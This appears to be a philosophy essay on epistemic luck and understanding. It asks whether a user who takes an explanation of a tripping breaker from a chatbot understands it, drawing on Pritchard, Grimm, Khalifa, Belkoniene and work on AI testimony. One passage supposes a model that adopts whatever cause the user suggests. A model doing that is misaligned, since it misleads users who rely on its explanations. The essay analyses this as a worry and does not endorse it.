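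But officials have fitted every other house in the city with a new type of breaker box. When one of these fails, it gives off sparks that ignite things stored in the basement. If Claudius had stopped at Livia's house instead, an electrician would have told him, again correctly, that a faulty breaker box had caused the fire. Claudius would have filled in the same story about overheated wires, but it would have been false. Boyd concludes that Claudius doesn't understand why Nero's house burned down.

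Something similar can easily happen with a reliable chatbot. It may give a true but brief answer, and the user may fill in a mechanism that happens to be right. A fuller answer reduces this kind of luck. If the electricians had mentioned overheated wires at Nero's house and sparks at Livia's, Claudius would have had nothing to fill in wrongly.

### Does Claudius need to know that the house is an exception?

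Boyd also supports this verdict by arguing that people who understand something can usually explain similar cases too. Claudius thinks Livia's fire is just like Nero's, so he would explain it wrongly. He has come across an exception without realising it.

Boyd compares him to someone learning chess. Pawns normally capture diagonally forward onto the square where the enemy piece stands. Under the *en passant* rule, a pawn can also capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares and landed beside it. Someone who sees the move and hears only that "pawns can capture en passant" has learned something true, but doesn't understand why the capture was allowed. Boyd thinks they would need to know the special circumstances in which the rule applies.

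Belkoniene replies that Claudius can correctly explain every fire that really is like Nero's, although he can't tell which fires those are. He lacks a fact about the scope of his explanation, but one can understand a case without knowing how many others are like it.

Belkoniene's example comes from physics. Crystals produce sharp diffraction patterns when exposed to electromagnetic waves, and scientists explained this by the way a crystal's atoms repeat regularly in all three dimensions. In 1984, Shechtman and colleagues reported a material, now called a quasicrystal, that produced sharp patterns without repeating in this way. The old explanation didn't cover this material, but that didn't show that scientists had failed to understand ordinary crystals. Belkoniene argues that Becky likewise understands why her chestnut broke, even though she would be wrong about the others.

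Belkoniene has the stronger argument in this exchange, and Boyd's chess example helps to show why. The enemy pawn's two-square advance is part of what makes an *en passant* capture legal, so a beginner who doesn't know about it is missing part of the explanation of the move. Claudius isn't missing any part of why Nero's house burned, because the new breaker boxes in other people's houses had nothing to do with it.

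The crystal example supports Belkoniene less than it first appears to. Before 1984, a physicist who gave the standard explanation for a crystal would almost always have been right, whereas Claudius and Becky would almost always have been wrong. The example shows that a person can understand a case while misjudging the scope of the explanation, but not that this is still possible when nearly every neighbouring case is different.

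One can fill this gap by imagining that the officials have so far refitted only Livia's house. Almost everyone would then agree that Claudius understands why Nero's house burned. As the officials refit more houses, nothing changes in Nero's house or in Claudius's grasp of what happened there, so it would be odd if his understanding gradually disappeared. But philosophers who deny that Henry knows he is looking at a barn already accept that a person's knowledge can disappear as other people put up façades down the road. Anyone who thinks that understanding is a kind of knowledge can say the same about Claudius's understanding.

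Hills would side with Belkoniene for a related reason. On her account, as Belkoniene describes it, understanding why something happened is mainly having cognitive control over the connection between the fact and its explanation. A person can have that control even if their belief in the explanation is true by luck.

### Fiona and Carmen

Khalifa's fallback position is that people like Becky may understand, but less well than they would if they also had knowledge. Khalifa calls such lucky understanding "a second-rate surrogate for explanatory knowledge". The question then becomes how well a lucky person understands.

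In Khalifa's case, a firefighter named Fiona examines the remains of Nero's house and correctly concludes that a faulty breaker box caused the fire. At the moment the breaker box failed, a grounding wire also shorted. The wire didn't start the fire but easily could have. If it had, it would have left exactly the same traces, and Fiona would still have blamed the breaker box. In Khalifa's 2017 version, a colleague named Carmen has all of Fiona's evidence but also considers the wire and rules it out with voltmeter readings.

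Both firefighters have the right explanation, but only Carmen has eliminated the rival that could easily have been true. Khalifa argues that good scientific practice aims to eliminate such rivals. In a controlled experiment, for example, researchers change one factor so that no other could be responsible for the result.

According to Belkoniene, Khalifa gives four reasons for saying that Carmen understands the fire better:

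- She sees how the two explanations relate to each other and to the voltmeter readings.
- She can answer more what-if questions, such as what the readings would have been if the wire had caused the fire.
- She has more true beliefs about the fire.
- Her success is a greater achievement, because she ruled out a difficult rival.

Belkoniene first objects that the comparison is unfair. Both women are experienced firefighters with the same information, so Fiona had as much reason as Carmen to suspect the wire and should have checked it before settling on the breaker box. If her understanding is worse, the cause may be careless reasoning rather than luck.

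Belkoniene therefore changes the case. Officials recently had workers install new grounding wires, which can't short, all over the city, and Fiona helped install some of them. The workers missed only Nero's house, and the fire has destroyed any sign of the omission. Carmen happens to know about it, so she takes the readings, but Fiona has no reason to. Fiona's conclusion is now reasonable but still unsafe, since the old wire could easily have been the cause.

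In this version, Belkoniene sees no reason to think that Carmen understands the fire better than Fiona does. Fiona knows how an old wire can start a fire and what the voltmeter would have shown if one had. Carmen has some extra true beliefs, but they are about a wire that played no part in the fire. Ruling out the wire was an achievement, but it improves her understanding only if we already assume, as Khalifa does, that the best understanding is a kind of knowledge.

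The revised case separates luck from carelessness, which the original didn't. But the two women aren't quite equal. If someone asked Fiona whether a short in the grounding wire could have burned down this house, she would wrongly say no. Belkoniene can answer that this question is about the house, whereas Fiona set out to explain the fire. That answer is fair if the only aim is to explain the fire, but an owner who plans to repair the house and keep the old wiring would be better off with Carmen's understanding.

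### What other people say about these cases

Kvanvig and Grimm both rely on what it seems natural to say about their cases. For *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo ran five experiments to find out what other people say. Their participants were adults in the United States recruited online.

In the first experiment, 154 people each read one of four stories about Becky and the chestnut:

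- The hammer normally breaks the chestnuts, and it breaks this one.
- Heat normally breaks them, but the hammer breaks this one, as in Grimm's case.
- The hammer breaks the chestnut, but Becky has accidentally eaten a hallucinogenic plant, and her hallucination happens to match what is in front of her.
- Heat breaks the chestnut, so Becky is wrong.

Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed either that Becky "knows why the chestnut exploded" or that she "understands why" it did. Agreement was high for Grimm's story and not significantly lower than for the ordinary one. It was close to the middle of the scale for the hallucination and very low when Becky was wrong. The ratings for knowing and understanding did not differ significantly in any of the four stories.

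In the second experiment, 46 people read either Grimm's story or the hallucination and answered questions about both knowing and understanding. If people distinguish between the two, seeing the questions side by side should have made that easier, but the team again found no difference. In a variant, the team asked whether Becky knows or understands *that* the chestnut exploded, instead of *why*. The average ratings for knowing and understanding were 6.62 and 6.50 for Grimm's story, and 4.22 and 4.33 for the hallucination.

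Another experiment, with 82 participants, used Kvanvig's Comanche reader. To make the danger obvious, the team had her reach for one of the inaccurate books just as someone else took it, so she took the accurate one instead. This made no significant difference to whether people said that she knew or understood why the Comanche dominated the plains. In a separate experiment with 98 people, the book's author had hallucinated its contents, which happened to be true. Ratings for knowing why and understanding why both fell. In the remaining experiment, with 80 people, a lightning strike created a man by chance, with true beliefs about Mercury's orbit. He received slightly lower ratings for both knowing and understanding than someone who had studied the subject.

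Most participants disagreed with Grimm about Becky and thought she understood. But they also thought she knew, which supports his broader claim that the two judgements go together. The results did not support Kvanvig's and Pritchard's claim that luck can remove knowledge without removing understanding.

The first three experiments had only about 20 people in each group, too few to rule out a modest difference. In the first experiment, Wilkenfeld and colleagues also excluded 132 people who had answered comprehension questions wrongly, almost as many as they kept, but including them didn't change the overall pattern.

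Carter and colleagues ran a larger study, with 448 participants, some recruited through philosophy blogs. One of their stories closely resembles the case of the twenty chatbots. Kate, a scientist, wants to know what caused a chemical reaction. She has several identical instruments on her table, and someone has tampered with all but one. By luck she picks the good one, which correctly indicates that oxygen was responsible. Any of the others would have indicated hydrogen. On a seven-point scale, participants gave an average rating of 5.66 for whether Kate understood why the reaction occurred, compared with 5.57 when all the instruments worked. The average ratings for knowledge were 5.28 and 5.68 respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

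Philosophers' answers were harder to interpret. Carter and colleagues combined Kate's story with a similar one and looked at participants who had a master's degree or doctorate in philosophy. Luck hardly affected this group's ratings for understanding (5.35 with luck, 5.24 without), but it lowered their ratings for knowledge (4.73 with luck, 5.49 without). Pritchard's theory predicts this pattern. However, the fall in the knowledge ratings wasn't significantly larger than among other participants, whose ratings fell from 5.88 to 5.67.

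The 24 people who rated their own expertise in epistemology as high gave answers closer to Grimm's view. Their average rating for understanding was 4.64 with luck and 5.85 without, and for knowledge it was 3.55 and 5.38. But 24 people is a very small sample to split between two conditions. Those who claimed moderate expertise rated understanding higher when luck was present, which none of these theories predicts. Neither result supports a firm conclusion.

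Khalifa could object that Kate's luck was only evidential, because she would have formed a different belief with a different instrument. Her story would then be a poor test of the philosophical dispute, but it is still a good guide to how people talk about a user who might have picked a worse chatbot. Most people would say that this user understands.

### Three kinds of luck with the breaker

Suppose again that the breaker user can do the arithmetic and answer what-if questions. The environment could still have misled this user in at least three ways.

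The first is the app store, where the user taps the only sound chatbot and could easily have tapped another.

In the second example, the chatbot is sound, but the dryer's cord really is damaged, like the grounding wire in Fiona's case. The cord holds and the overload trips the breaker, but the cord could easily have shorted and tripped it first. The wattages would have been the same, so the user would have got the same answer and believed it.

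The third resembles Claudius's case. The neighbours own the same heater and dryer, and their power goes off too, but they have 25-amp breakers so worn that they trip at 20 amps. The chatbot's whole answer is that the two appliances together draw more than the breaker will carry, which is true in every apartment. The user adds that 22.5 amps exceeds the breaker's rating, which is true of the user's 15-amp breaker but false of the neighbours' 25-amp breakers.

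The table shows roughly what each position implies about whether the user understands why their own breaker trips.

| | Worse chatbots within reach | Damaged cord could have been the cause | Neighbours' breakers trip for another reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kvanvig | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pritchard | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Belkoniene | Yes | Yes, if the user had no reason to suspect the cord | Yes |
| Khalifa | Yes, if the user can evaluate the explanation | Less well than a user who ruled out the cord | Less well than a user who ruled out wear |
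| Boyd | Yes | No | No |
| Grimm | Usually | No | No |

Hills belongs with Kvanvig and Pritchard here. Sliwa and Riaz would say that the user in the app store both knows and understands.

The first column is the most useful for judging whether a real user understands, because it contains so little disagreement. If the answer clearly came from a sound model, the fact that the user might have opened a bad chatbot instead is not a good reason to deny understanding. Grimm's "usually" leaves room for an exception when the user has also been trying the other apps and believing everything they produced.

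The case of the damaged cord needs more care, and Belkoniene's distinction between luck and carelessness helps. A user can reasonably accept the overload explanation without checking if the dryer is new and its cord looks fine. But a visibly frayed cord is a reason for suspicion, so the user should first run the dryer alone a few times. Without that test, their grounds for accepting the explanation are weak, whatever one thinks about luck.

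In the case of the neighbours' breakers, the judge can separate two questions that Boyd treats as one. The user understands why the breaker at home trips, but doesn't know which other breakers the explanation applies to. This matters once the user gives advice. A neighbour told to buy a smaller dryer might solve the problem for a while and never find out that the breaker needs replacing.

A model that is sensitive to wording raises a different problem, because the same source would give both the right answer and the wrong ones. Grimm counts a source as good if it is more likely than not to be accurate about the subject, or if it meets whatever higher standard of reliability applies. A model that fails on one or two odd wordings can still be a good source, which puts its user in much the same position as the user in the app store. If the model fails on most sensible wordings, it is a bad source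 that happened to be right, and Grimm would deny that the user gains knowledge or understanding from it.

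## Deciding whether a source that is right by accident can give understanding

In Pritchard's first house-fire case, Nero is lucky to ask a real firefighter, but the firefighter does know what caused the fire. In the second case, the woman in uniform is on her way to a costume party and knows nothing about the fire. She makes up an answer, a faulty breaker box, which happens to be correct.

Pritchard thinks that this time Nero neither knows nor understands why his house is burning, because he has consulted "merely someone in fancy dress" (quoted in Belkoniene). Most readers will probably agree, but the partygoer was right by accident and also didn't understand the fire herself, and either fault could explain the verdict. If the accident is what matters, a chatbot can give understanding as long as its answers depend on the facts. But if the source has to understand what it explains, a chatbot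 that understands nothing can't give understanding, however accurate it is.

### The clerk and the investigator

One can separate the two faults by changing the case. Suppose Nero phones the fire station, and a clerk reads him the investigator's finding, "faulty breaker box". The clerk does not know what a breaker box is, but Nero does, and he works out how a faulty one could have set fire to his house. The clerk understands nothing about the fire, yet Nero seems to understand it as well as if he had spoken to the investigator.

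Now suppose Nero reaches the investigator herself, who has examined his house and understands perfectly why it burned. She mistakes him for the owner of another house and tells him what caused that fire, which also happened to be a faulty breaker box. If the other fire had started in a chimney, she would have told him it started in a chimney. Nero has spoken to someone who understands why his house burned, but he is hardly better off than he was with the partygoer.

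These cases suggest that the problem for understanding is that the source is right by accident. Nero's mistake about the partygoer's job probably does little harm by itself. If she had been an electrician in costume who had just inspected the breaker box, her answer would have been a good one, even though he took her for a firefighter.

### What the hearer adds

In *A Defense of Lucky Understanding* (2012), Kevin Morris disputes Pritchard's verdict even for the original partygoer. According to Belkoniene, Morris thinks the verdict rests on the principle that nobody can come to understand why something happened on the word of a person who doesn't understand it. Morris gives several reasons to think people can. Khalifa cites Morris as holding that even the kind of luck in the sheep case is compatible with understanding.

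The clerk case is a good reason to reject the principle, but rejecting it isn't enough to show that Nero understands in the partygoer case, because the partygoer was still right by accident. A defender of lucky understanding also has to show that the accident doesn't matter. The most promising way is to point to how much Nero contributes himself. He gets only the words "a faulty breaker box" from the partygoer. His knowledge of current, heat and dry timber, and his grasp of how they fit together, are not due to luck.

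Rohwer (2014), in *Lucky understanding without knowledge*, similarly describes a case in which a bad source supplies only part of the information that makes up a person's understanding. The case is modelled on scientific collaboration, where each team member relies on the others for some of the results. Rohwer concludes that understanding is not a kind of knowledge. The breaker user is in a similar position, having taken only the word "overload" from the chatbot. The user read the wattages from the labels and perhaps learned at school that currents add up.

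This defence shows that Nero understands something, but not necessarily why his house burned. He understands how a faulty breaker box *can* burn down a house, and he would have understood that even if a candle had started this fire. To understand why *this* house burned, he also has to settle on the breaker box as the cause, rather than a candle, a chimney or an arsonist. He took only that choice from the partygoer, who made it at random, so he got from a possible explanation to the actual one by luck.

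Kvanvig could reply that this only explains why Nero lacks knowledge. I doubt another example would settle the dispute, since the two sides disagree about whether understanding an event requires some link to what actually caused it.

### Khalifa's conditions and the missing half

Khalifa objects that Nero's luck is only evidential in this case too, meaning that he was lucky to get good evidence. The objection is weaker here because the partygoer's guess had no connection with the fire, so it is hard to count the guess as good evidence.

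In a 2017 book, Khalifa set out what a genuine case of intervening luck about an explanation would look like, and Belkoniene quotes the conditions. Let *p* be the event, *q* the explanation the person believes, and *r* another explanation. The belief that *q* explains *p* is lucky in the relevant way if both of these hold:

1. *q* really does explain *p*, but what produced the belief is the fact that *r* explains *p*.
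2. In a nearby situation, everything is the same except that the belief is false.

Suppose someone has spilled solvent in Nero's kitchen. The breaker box fails, a spark lands in the solvent, and the house burns down. Without the solvent, the spark would have gone out. Nero smells the solvent, mistakes it for burnt wiring, and concludes that the breaker box caused the fire. He is right, but if a cigarette had lit the solvent instead, he would have smelled the same thing, drawn the same conclusion, and been wrong.

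Belkoniene points out that anyone who meets these conditions has only "half of the story". Both explanations are correct, and the person believes only one. Nero can't say why a spark became a blaze, because he doesn't know about the solvent. Learning about it would improve his understanding, but only because it would give him the rest of the explanation. Belkoniene concludes that a person can understand something despite intervening luck, though never to the fullest extent, a limit that doesn't apply to environmental luck.

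This seems right about cases that meet Khalifa's conditions, but those cases are a small part of what people usually call intervening luck. Suppose a passing cart spilled the solvent in the street, and it has nothing to do with the fire. Nero smells it, makes the same mistake and reaches the same true conclusion. He is no longer missing any part of the explanation, yet he is just as lucky as before. This version is also closer to the original sheep case, in which the dog is not a second sheep. The partygoer case doesn't fit the conditions either, since no second explanation of the fire led her to her guess.

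So an incomplete explanation can't be the problem in all these cases. If Nero fails to understand, it must be because the actual cause of the fire didn't influence his belief. Belkoniene would probably deny that he fails to understand. On Belkoniene's account, understanding requires a correct explanation, good reason to expect it to be correct, and a grasp of how the event depends on what the explanation cites. Nero had good reason to believe a woman in a firefighter's uniform, so even in the partygoer case he seems to meet all three requirements.

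### Two teachers who don't believe their lessons

Philosophers have also described sources who, unlike the clerk who only had to read out a sentence, explain a whole subject well without accepting the explanation. Jennifer Lackey's example is Stella, a creationist who teaches her pupils the theory of evolution accurately. Malfatti adds Lilith, a science teacher whose principal asks her for a seminar on climate change. Lilith reads the right sources and explains in detail how greenhouse gas emissions warm the planet. She privately thinks the warming is natural and will reverse by itself, but considers it a teacher's duty to present the view of most scientists.

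Lilith's students seem to come away understanding why the planet is warming. Whether Lilith understands it too is open to dispute, since one could say that anyone who can explain a subject so well must understand it. Malfatti answers, and Baggio accepts, that Lilith understands the *theory* of climate change but not climate change itself, because she hasn't made the theory part of her own view of the world. A logician can similarly master a rival's theory of valid argument without accepting it as an account of which arguments are valid. If this is correct, the students understand something that their teacher does not.

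Malfatti argues that the teachers' success isn't luck. Each woman knows what the theory she teaches implies and what evidence supports it, and Lilith can even draw conclusions from hers that nobody has drawn before. If they taught what they believe, they would be worse teachers, because they would spread false beliefs.

Robert Audi has raised a worry about teachers like these. If Stella and Lilith will teach a theory they reject because the principal asks them to, they might also teach that the Earth is flat if asked. Their students would then have been lucky to have a reasonable principal. Malfatti replies that the two teachers follow the best available evidence, not just orders, so there is no nearby situation in which they teach that the Earth is flat. Malfatti accepts that the worry would probably apply to a teacher without this commitment, who might teach falsehoods for a large enough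 raise.

Lilith and the partygoer both give explanations they don't believe, but only Lilith's depends on the evidence. If the evidence had shown that volcanoes were warming the planet, she would have taught that. The partygoer would have been no more likely to mention a candle if one had started the fire.

A chatbot that adds the two currents and compares the sum with the breaker's rating is like Lilith in this respect, whether or not it believes or understands anything. A chatbot that gives a fixed warning about overloads is more like a partygoer who gives every homeowner the same answer.

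Audi's worry also applies here, with the user in the role of the principal. A model that adopts whatever cause the user suggests is like a teacher who would teach anything on request. Malfatti tested ChatGPT 4.0 for this with two prompts. When Malfatti wrote "I think the Earth is flat", ChatGPT pointed to the scientific consensus and recommended looking at the evidence. When Malfatti asked for help in convincing friends, it listed flat-Earthers' arguments and added that the evidence doesn't support them. Both replies were good, but two exchanges on such a notorious topic are weak evidence of how the same system would have responded to a false suggestion about a dryer.

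In another of Malfatti's tests, the system couldn't have known the right answer. Malfatti mentioned seeing wild flamingos at Lake Constance, and the chatbot gave three possible explanations: the birds had strayed while migrating, escaped from captivity, or been set free. It also suggested asking local wildlife authorities. Malfatti thinks a good teacher would do much the same. But even though the chatbot's answer was sound, a user who picks one of the three explanations because it sounds nicest, and happens to be right, has made a lucky guess and taken over the partygoer's role.

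### Can a source give what it lacks?

The idea that a source must have what it gives is more general than Pritchard's case. Baggio calls principles of this kind counter-closure principles. An ordinary closure principle says that knowledge extends from premises to the conclusions a person competently draws from them. A counter-closure principle works backwards, from what someone has gained to what must have been there already. Baggio discusses three:

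- **Inference:** if you believe a conclusion solely because you competently inferred it from a premise, and you know the conclusion, then you know the premise.
- **Testimony:** if you believe something solely on a speaker's testimony, and you know it, then the speaker knows it.
- **Understanding:** if your beliefs about a phenomenon rest solely on a speaker's testimony, and you understand the phenomenon, then the speaker understands it.

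Even the first principle, which seems the most secure, has a good counterexample. In a case from the philosopher Ted Warfield, a man looks at his watch and reasons that it is exactly 2:58, so he isn't late for his 7 p.m. meeting. It is actually 2:57. His premise is false, so he doesn't know it, but he surely knows that he isn't late.

Baggio compares the man with the watch to someone who sees a classmate, Nogot, driving a Ford and infers that somebody in the class owns one. The conclusion is true only because another classmate, Havit, owns a Ford. If the man with the watch learned that his premise was false, he could still draw the same conclusion from "it's about 2:58", but the person who saw Nogot would have no other premise to use.

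The same test helps with the breaker case. If told that "overload" was a stock reply, a user who already had the two wattages and the breaker's rating in mind could answer that the load still comes to 22.5 amps. But one who had merely believed the chatbot would have no reason left to blame an overload rather than a damaged cord.

Baggio uses Lilith and an imaginary medical system, HealthBot-X, to argue against the principle about understanding. In the medical case, Tom has had muscle weakness, pain and episodes of paralysis for over five years, and no doctor can explain them. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and medical history into the system. Its output suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test. The doctors review the output, come to believe the diagnosis and eventually confirm it. Baggio argues that they have gained understanding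 from a source that has none.

Someone could defend the principle by pointing to the word "solely". The doctors ran a test and used years of medical training, so their understanding didn't rest solely on the output. Baggio answers that they had a basic understanding before the test, from the output alone, and a better one afterwards. This reply addresses the test but not the training.

The defender still faces a dilemma. Hearers always use their own knowledge to make sense of an explanation, even one as short as "traffic". If "solely" rules that out, hardly anyone gains understanding solely from testimony, and the principle applies to almost no real cases. If "solely" allows for that knowledge, then Tom's doctors, Lilith's students and the man who phoned the clerk all count against the principle. Either way, the principle gives no good reason to deny that a chatbot's user understands.

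A weaker principle, which requires only that the first person in the chain knew, is more plausible for testimony about facts. Lilith's students could then gain knowledge because climate scientists had it, and Nero could gain it from the clerk because the investigator had it. But a chatbot's answer about the breaker doesn't start with someone who knew it. Electricians know that overloads trip breakers, and their writing shaped the model's answers, but no electrician has looked at this circuit. Baggio's example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicted protein structures that biologists had not managed to work out. If people can learn a protein's structure from such a prediction, even the weaker principle is false for AI.

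### Passing understanding on and causing it

In all these examples the hearer ends up understanding, but it doesn't follow that the source passed its understanding on. A friend who tells you when the train leaves passes on knowledge she already has. A diagram of a household circuit can help you understand why a breaker trips without passing on any understanding, because it has none.

Baggio describes this as the difference between transmitting understanding and generating it, and thinks AI can generate it. If Myles Burnyeat was right that understanding never passes from speaker to hearer, then human teachers can't transmit it either. Even an excellent teacher can only help students work out the connections for themselves. In that case, an AI's lack of understanding would not make it a different kind of source from a teacher, though it might still make the AI a worse one. DuVall (2026) takes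 a similar view of individual users in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, denying that current language models understand anything but accepting that they can be powerful tools for helping a person understand.

But causing understanding doesn't require much of a source, and even the partygoer can do it. Suppose her guess leads Nero to examine the breaker box, where he wouldn't otherwise have looked, and he finds the burnt contacts where the fire began. He then understands why his house burned. He now believes the explanation because of what he found, so it no longer matters that she was guessing.

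Baggio's medical case has a similar weakness. Baggio argues that the system is important partly because the doctors would probably not have thought of the antibody test without it. That shows the output helped cause their understanding, but a lucky guess could have done the same. To show that the output gave them understanding *before* the test, Baggio also needs the stipulation that HealthBot-X is reliable.

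Judging a user's understanding requires asking both whether the chatbot led to it and what the user's belief in the explanation is based on now. If that belief is still based on the chatbot's word, it matters a great deal whether the chatbot was right by accident.

### Testimony or an instrument reading?

Another way to argue that the counter-closure principles don't apply to AI is to deny that its output is testimony. A thermometer doesn't have to know the temperature for people to learn it from the reading. If a chatbot is more like a thermometer than a human speaker, principles about speakers don't apply to it.

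Freiman identifies three assumptions that lead philosophers to exclude machines from testimony. A speaker must intend to tell somebody something, must be open to criticism as a rational and responsible person, and must be someone who could betray our trust, rather than something we only rely on, like a bridge. Freiman accepts that chatbots fail these conditions, and proposes a separate category of "AI-testimony". To qualify, the output must state or imply a proposition, an AI must have generated it without direct human involvement, and receiving it must feel much like hearing it from a person.

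These conditions distinguish two kinds of stock reply. If the developers wrote the overload warning themselves, it is like a recorded announcement at a railway station, which Freiman excludes. If the model composed the answer, it can count as AI-testimony, even if it would have come out the same for almost any breaker. But counting as AI-testimony doesn't settle whether the user has learned anything. Freiman's definition of getting *knowledge* by AI-testimony adds only that the proposition must be true. Under that definition, a user could gain knowledge from an AI's lucky guess, so it needs a further condition to rule out luck.

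Baggio has a suggestion that could help. A heart has no intentions, and nobody blames it when it fails, but we can still ask whether it pumped blood, whether it did so in the normal way, and whether it does so reliably. We can ask similar questions about a system whose function is to give correct information. A fixed warning that happens to fit the user's circuit does give correct information. But if its function was to diagnose the fault, it did not do so in the normal way and does not do so reliably, because it would have given the same diagnosis for a damaged cord.

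*Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) shifts attention from the machine to the user. Someone who reads "overload" and believes it is treating the chatbot as a testifier. Someone who interprets the output, and perhaps believes something different from what it states, is treating the chatbot as an instrument. Iizuka's example is a clock deliberately set ten minutes fast. Its owner sees 1:55 and knows that it is about 1:45. The clock is useful because it is always wrong by the same amount. Stability, which Iizuka defines as a constant relation between an instrument's output and the world, therefore matters more for an instrument than truth.

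This explains what is wrong with the fixed warning. The warning stays the same whether or not it fits the state of the circuit. It is like a stopped clock, which is right twice a day but can't be used to learn the time even then. However users interpret the warning, they can infer from it only that the question mentioned a space heater.

Users who take answers at face value can still protect themselves by rejecting those that seem wrong. Iizuka illustrates this with a source that is right 60% of the time and a user who judges its answers correctly 90% of the time. Out of 100 answers, 60 are true, and the user accepts 54 of them. Of the 40 false answers, the user accepts 4. So about 93% of the accepted answers (54 of 58) are true.

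The calculation shows that a careful user can get mostly true beliefs from a mediocre source, but not that any one of those beliefs is safe. The 90% is also an assumption. Iizuka notes that we don't know how well people can detect an AI's errors, since an AI may not give the signs that people give when they are wrong. A fluent but mistaken diagnosis of a damaged cord might easily pass the filter.

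DuVall thinks a language model can have eight of eleven marks of a credible expert, which include a good track record and consistent judgements. Yet DuVall denies that models can be credible as ordinary testifiers. One reason is Lackey's requirement that testimony be given in a suitable environment. In her example, a visitor asks the only truthful person in Smithville what city he is in. DuVall thinks consulting a chatbot is similar, because chatbots have been unreliable on so many topics.

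This objection is weaker for a narrow topic on which the chatbot is reliable. Even where the chatbot is unreliable, the luck in Lackey's example is environmental, and many philosophers think a person can gain understanding despite environmental luck.

DuVall's other, more relevant point is that how a source reaches its results matters as well as how often it is right. If two laboratories publish equally accurate results, one by doing careful research and the other by consulting a magic 8-ball, a toy that gives random answers, DuVall says we should trust the first more. I agree, but the example is ambiguous. If the toy's answers are random, the second laboratory has repeated the partygoer's luck many times, and its record doesn't help predict its next result. If the toy would still be right whatever the facts were, something must connect it to those facts, and it is a strange kind of instrument.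 A user would have good reason to rely on it, even if nobody could explain how it worked.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, would leave the concept of testimony as it is. Current AIs probably have no intention to communicate, so Bell thinks they are probably not testifiers. Bell also doubts that new definitions like Freiman's help much with the questions we want to answer. Bell recommends treating an AI *as if* it were a human testifier, the way a scientist uses a model, while keeping track of where the comparison fails.

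This works well for the stock reply. A receptionist at an electrician's office might read "Your circuit is overloaded" from a card to everyone who mentions a heater. A caller whose circuit is overloaded is no better informed than one with a damaged cord. The comparison doesn't depend on what the receptionist intends or understands, so we can apply it to the chatbot without deciding whether its output is testimony.

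### What each position implies about a stock reply

Suppose the chatbot's whole answer is the fixed warning, which happens to be correct. The user sees how two currents can add up to an overload and can answer what-if questions about it, but hasn't yet worked out the total for this circuit or tested the dryer. The table gives the rule each position implies.

| Position | Rule for the judge | Does this user understand why the breaker trips? |
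|---|---|---|
| Kvanvig and Morris | Ignore how the answer came about, and ask whether it is true and the user grasps it. | Yes |
| Belkoniene | Ask also whether the user had good reason to expect a correct answer. | Yes, if the chatbot seemed trustworthy |
| Khalifa | Ask whether the user can rule out the other likely causes. | Only if the user can rule out a damaged cord |
| Pritchard | Deny understanding if the source was right by accident. | No |
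| Grimm | Ask whether the source is likely enough to be right about such circuits. | No, unless the warning is usually correct |
| Malfatti and Baggio | Ask whether the source is competent and stable, whatever it believes. | Not from the warning alone |
| Counter-closure about understanding | Ask whether the source itself understands. | No, and a better answer from the same chatbot wouldn't help |

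The last rule is the easiest to reject, because it would also deny understanding to Lilith's students. Of the others, I find Pritchard's verdict the most convincing for the fixed warning. The user understands how an overload trips a breaker, but has no reason connected with this circuit to think an overload tripped its breaker.

The verdict is less clear for a stock reply that reflects what most electricians advise. Grimm could count the model as a good source if overloads are common enough. Anyone judging the source should at least ask whether the reply would be right in less common cases. If the user's dryer had a damaged cord, the same advice would point to the wrong cause.

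The user can also make the chatbot's fault matter much less by checking the explanation. Adding the two currents shows that the appliances together draw enough to trip the breaker, and running the dryer alone helps rule out the cord. The user's belief then rests on the labels, the sum and the test. The stock reply prompted those checks, much as a guess prompted Nero to look at his breaker box.

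## Checking what the user can do with the explanation

A user can get a correct explanation from an excellent source and still not understand. In Pritchard's example, a father's house has burned down because of faulty wiring, and he tells his young son the cause when the son asks. The father understands how the wiring started the fire, so he isn't right by accident. But the son "has no conception of how faulty wiring might cause a fire" (Pritchard, quoted in Boyd, *Testifying Understanding*, 2015), so Pritchard concludes that he doesn't understand why his house burned down.

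### Does the child understand a little?

An argument in Grimm's *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How* (2019) suggests that Pritchard's verdict is too strict. Grimm was waiting for a train in London when he heard over the intercom that a passenger's illness had caused the delay. He didn't learn what the illness was or how it had held up the train, but he could now rule out a terrorist incident, faulty equipment and a strike. Grimm calls this a foothold of understanding, which he could add to later. He thinks that passing on a little understanding still counts as passing on understanding, just as someone who gives you a mild case of flu has still given you the flu.

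By the same reasoning, the son understands a little if he can now rule out a candle or a lightning strike. But he understands less than Grimm, who already knew roughly how a sick passenger can stop a train. The son has no idea how a wire can start a fire, so he has mostly gained a better question to ask next.

Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, doubts that the case separates knowing why from understanding why. Someone in the son's position could naturally say "I know it was the wiring, but I don't really know why the house burned down", and could just as naturally say that they understand why it burned down but don't get how the fire started. Hills thinks most people would find nothing odd in "you know why, but you don't understand why", and Hazlett replies that it would be interesting to test this. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, whom Boyd cites, give Hills some support by arguing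 that understanding why something happened requires a deeper explanation than knowing why.

An evaluator can avoid much of this dispute by reporting what the user can do, since "understands a little" and "doesn't understand" may describe the same person.

### Six questions about the breaker

According to Hills, a person needs six abilities to have control over the link between an event and its explanation. The table lists a question about each ability for the breaker user, whose heater draws 12.5 amps and dryer draws 10 on a 15-amp breaker. The user should answer with the chatbot closed, because otherwise the answers may come from the chatbot.

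| Ability | Question | Passing answer | Failing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | An electrician says the heater "leaves no room" for the dryer. What does she mean? | The heater leaves only 2.5 amps, and the dryer needs 10. | There's no free socket near the heater. |
| Explain it in your own words | Why does the power go off? Don't use the word "overload". | The two together draw more current than the breaker allows, so it cuts the power. | The circuit has too much load on it. |
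| Infer the event from the explanation | A 15-amp breaker is carrying 22.5 amps. What will happen? | It will trip. | The dryer will blow cooler air. |
| Do the same in a similar case | A 12-amp toaster oven and an 11-amp kettle share a 20-amp circuit. What happens if both run? | The breaker trips, because 23 is more than 20. | Nothing. It only happens with hair dryers. |
| Find the explanation, given the event | The breaker has just tripped with the heater and dryer on. Is that because of the wattages or the time of day? | The wattages. They add up to more than the breaker can carry. | The time of day. Everyone uses power in the evening. |
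| Do the same in a similar case | An office breaker trips whenever someone prints while a portable heater is on. Why? | The two probably draw too much together. I'd check the labels. | Printers must interfere with heaters. |

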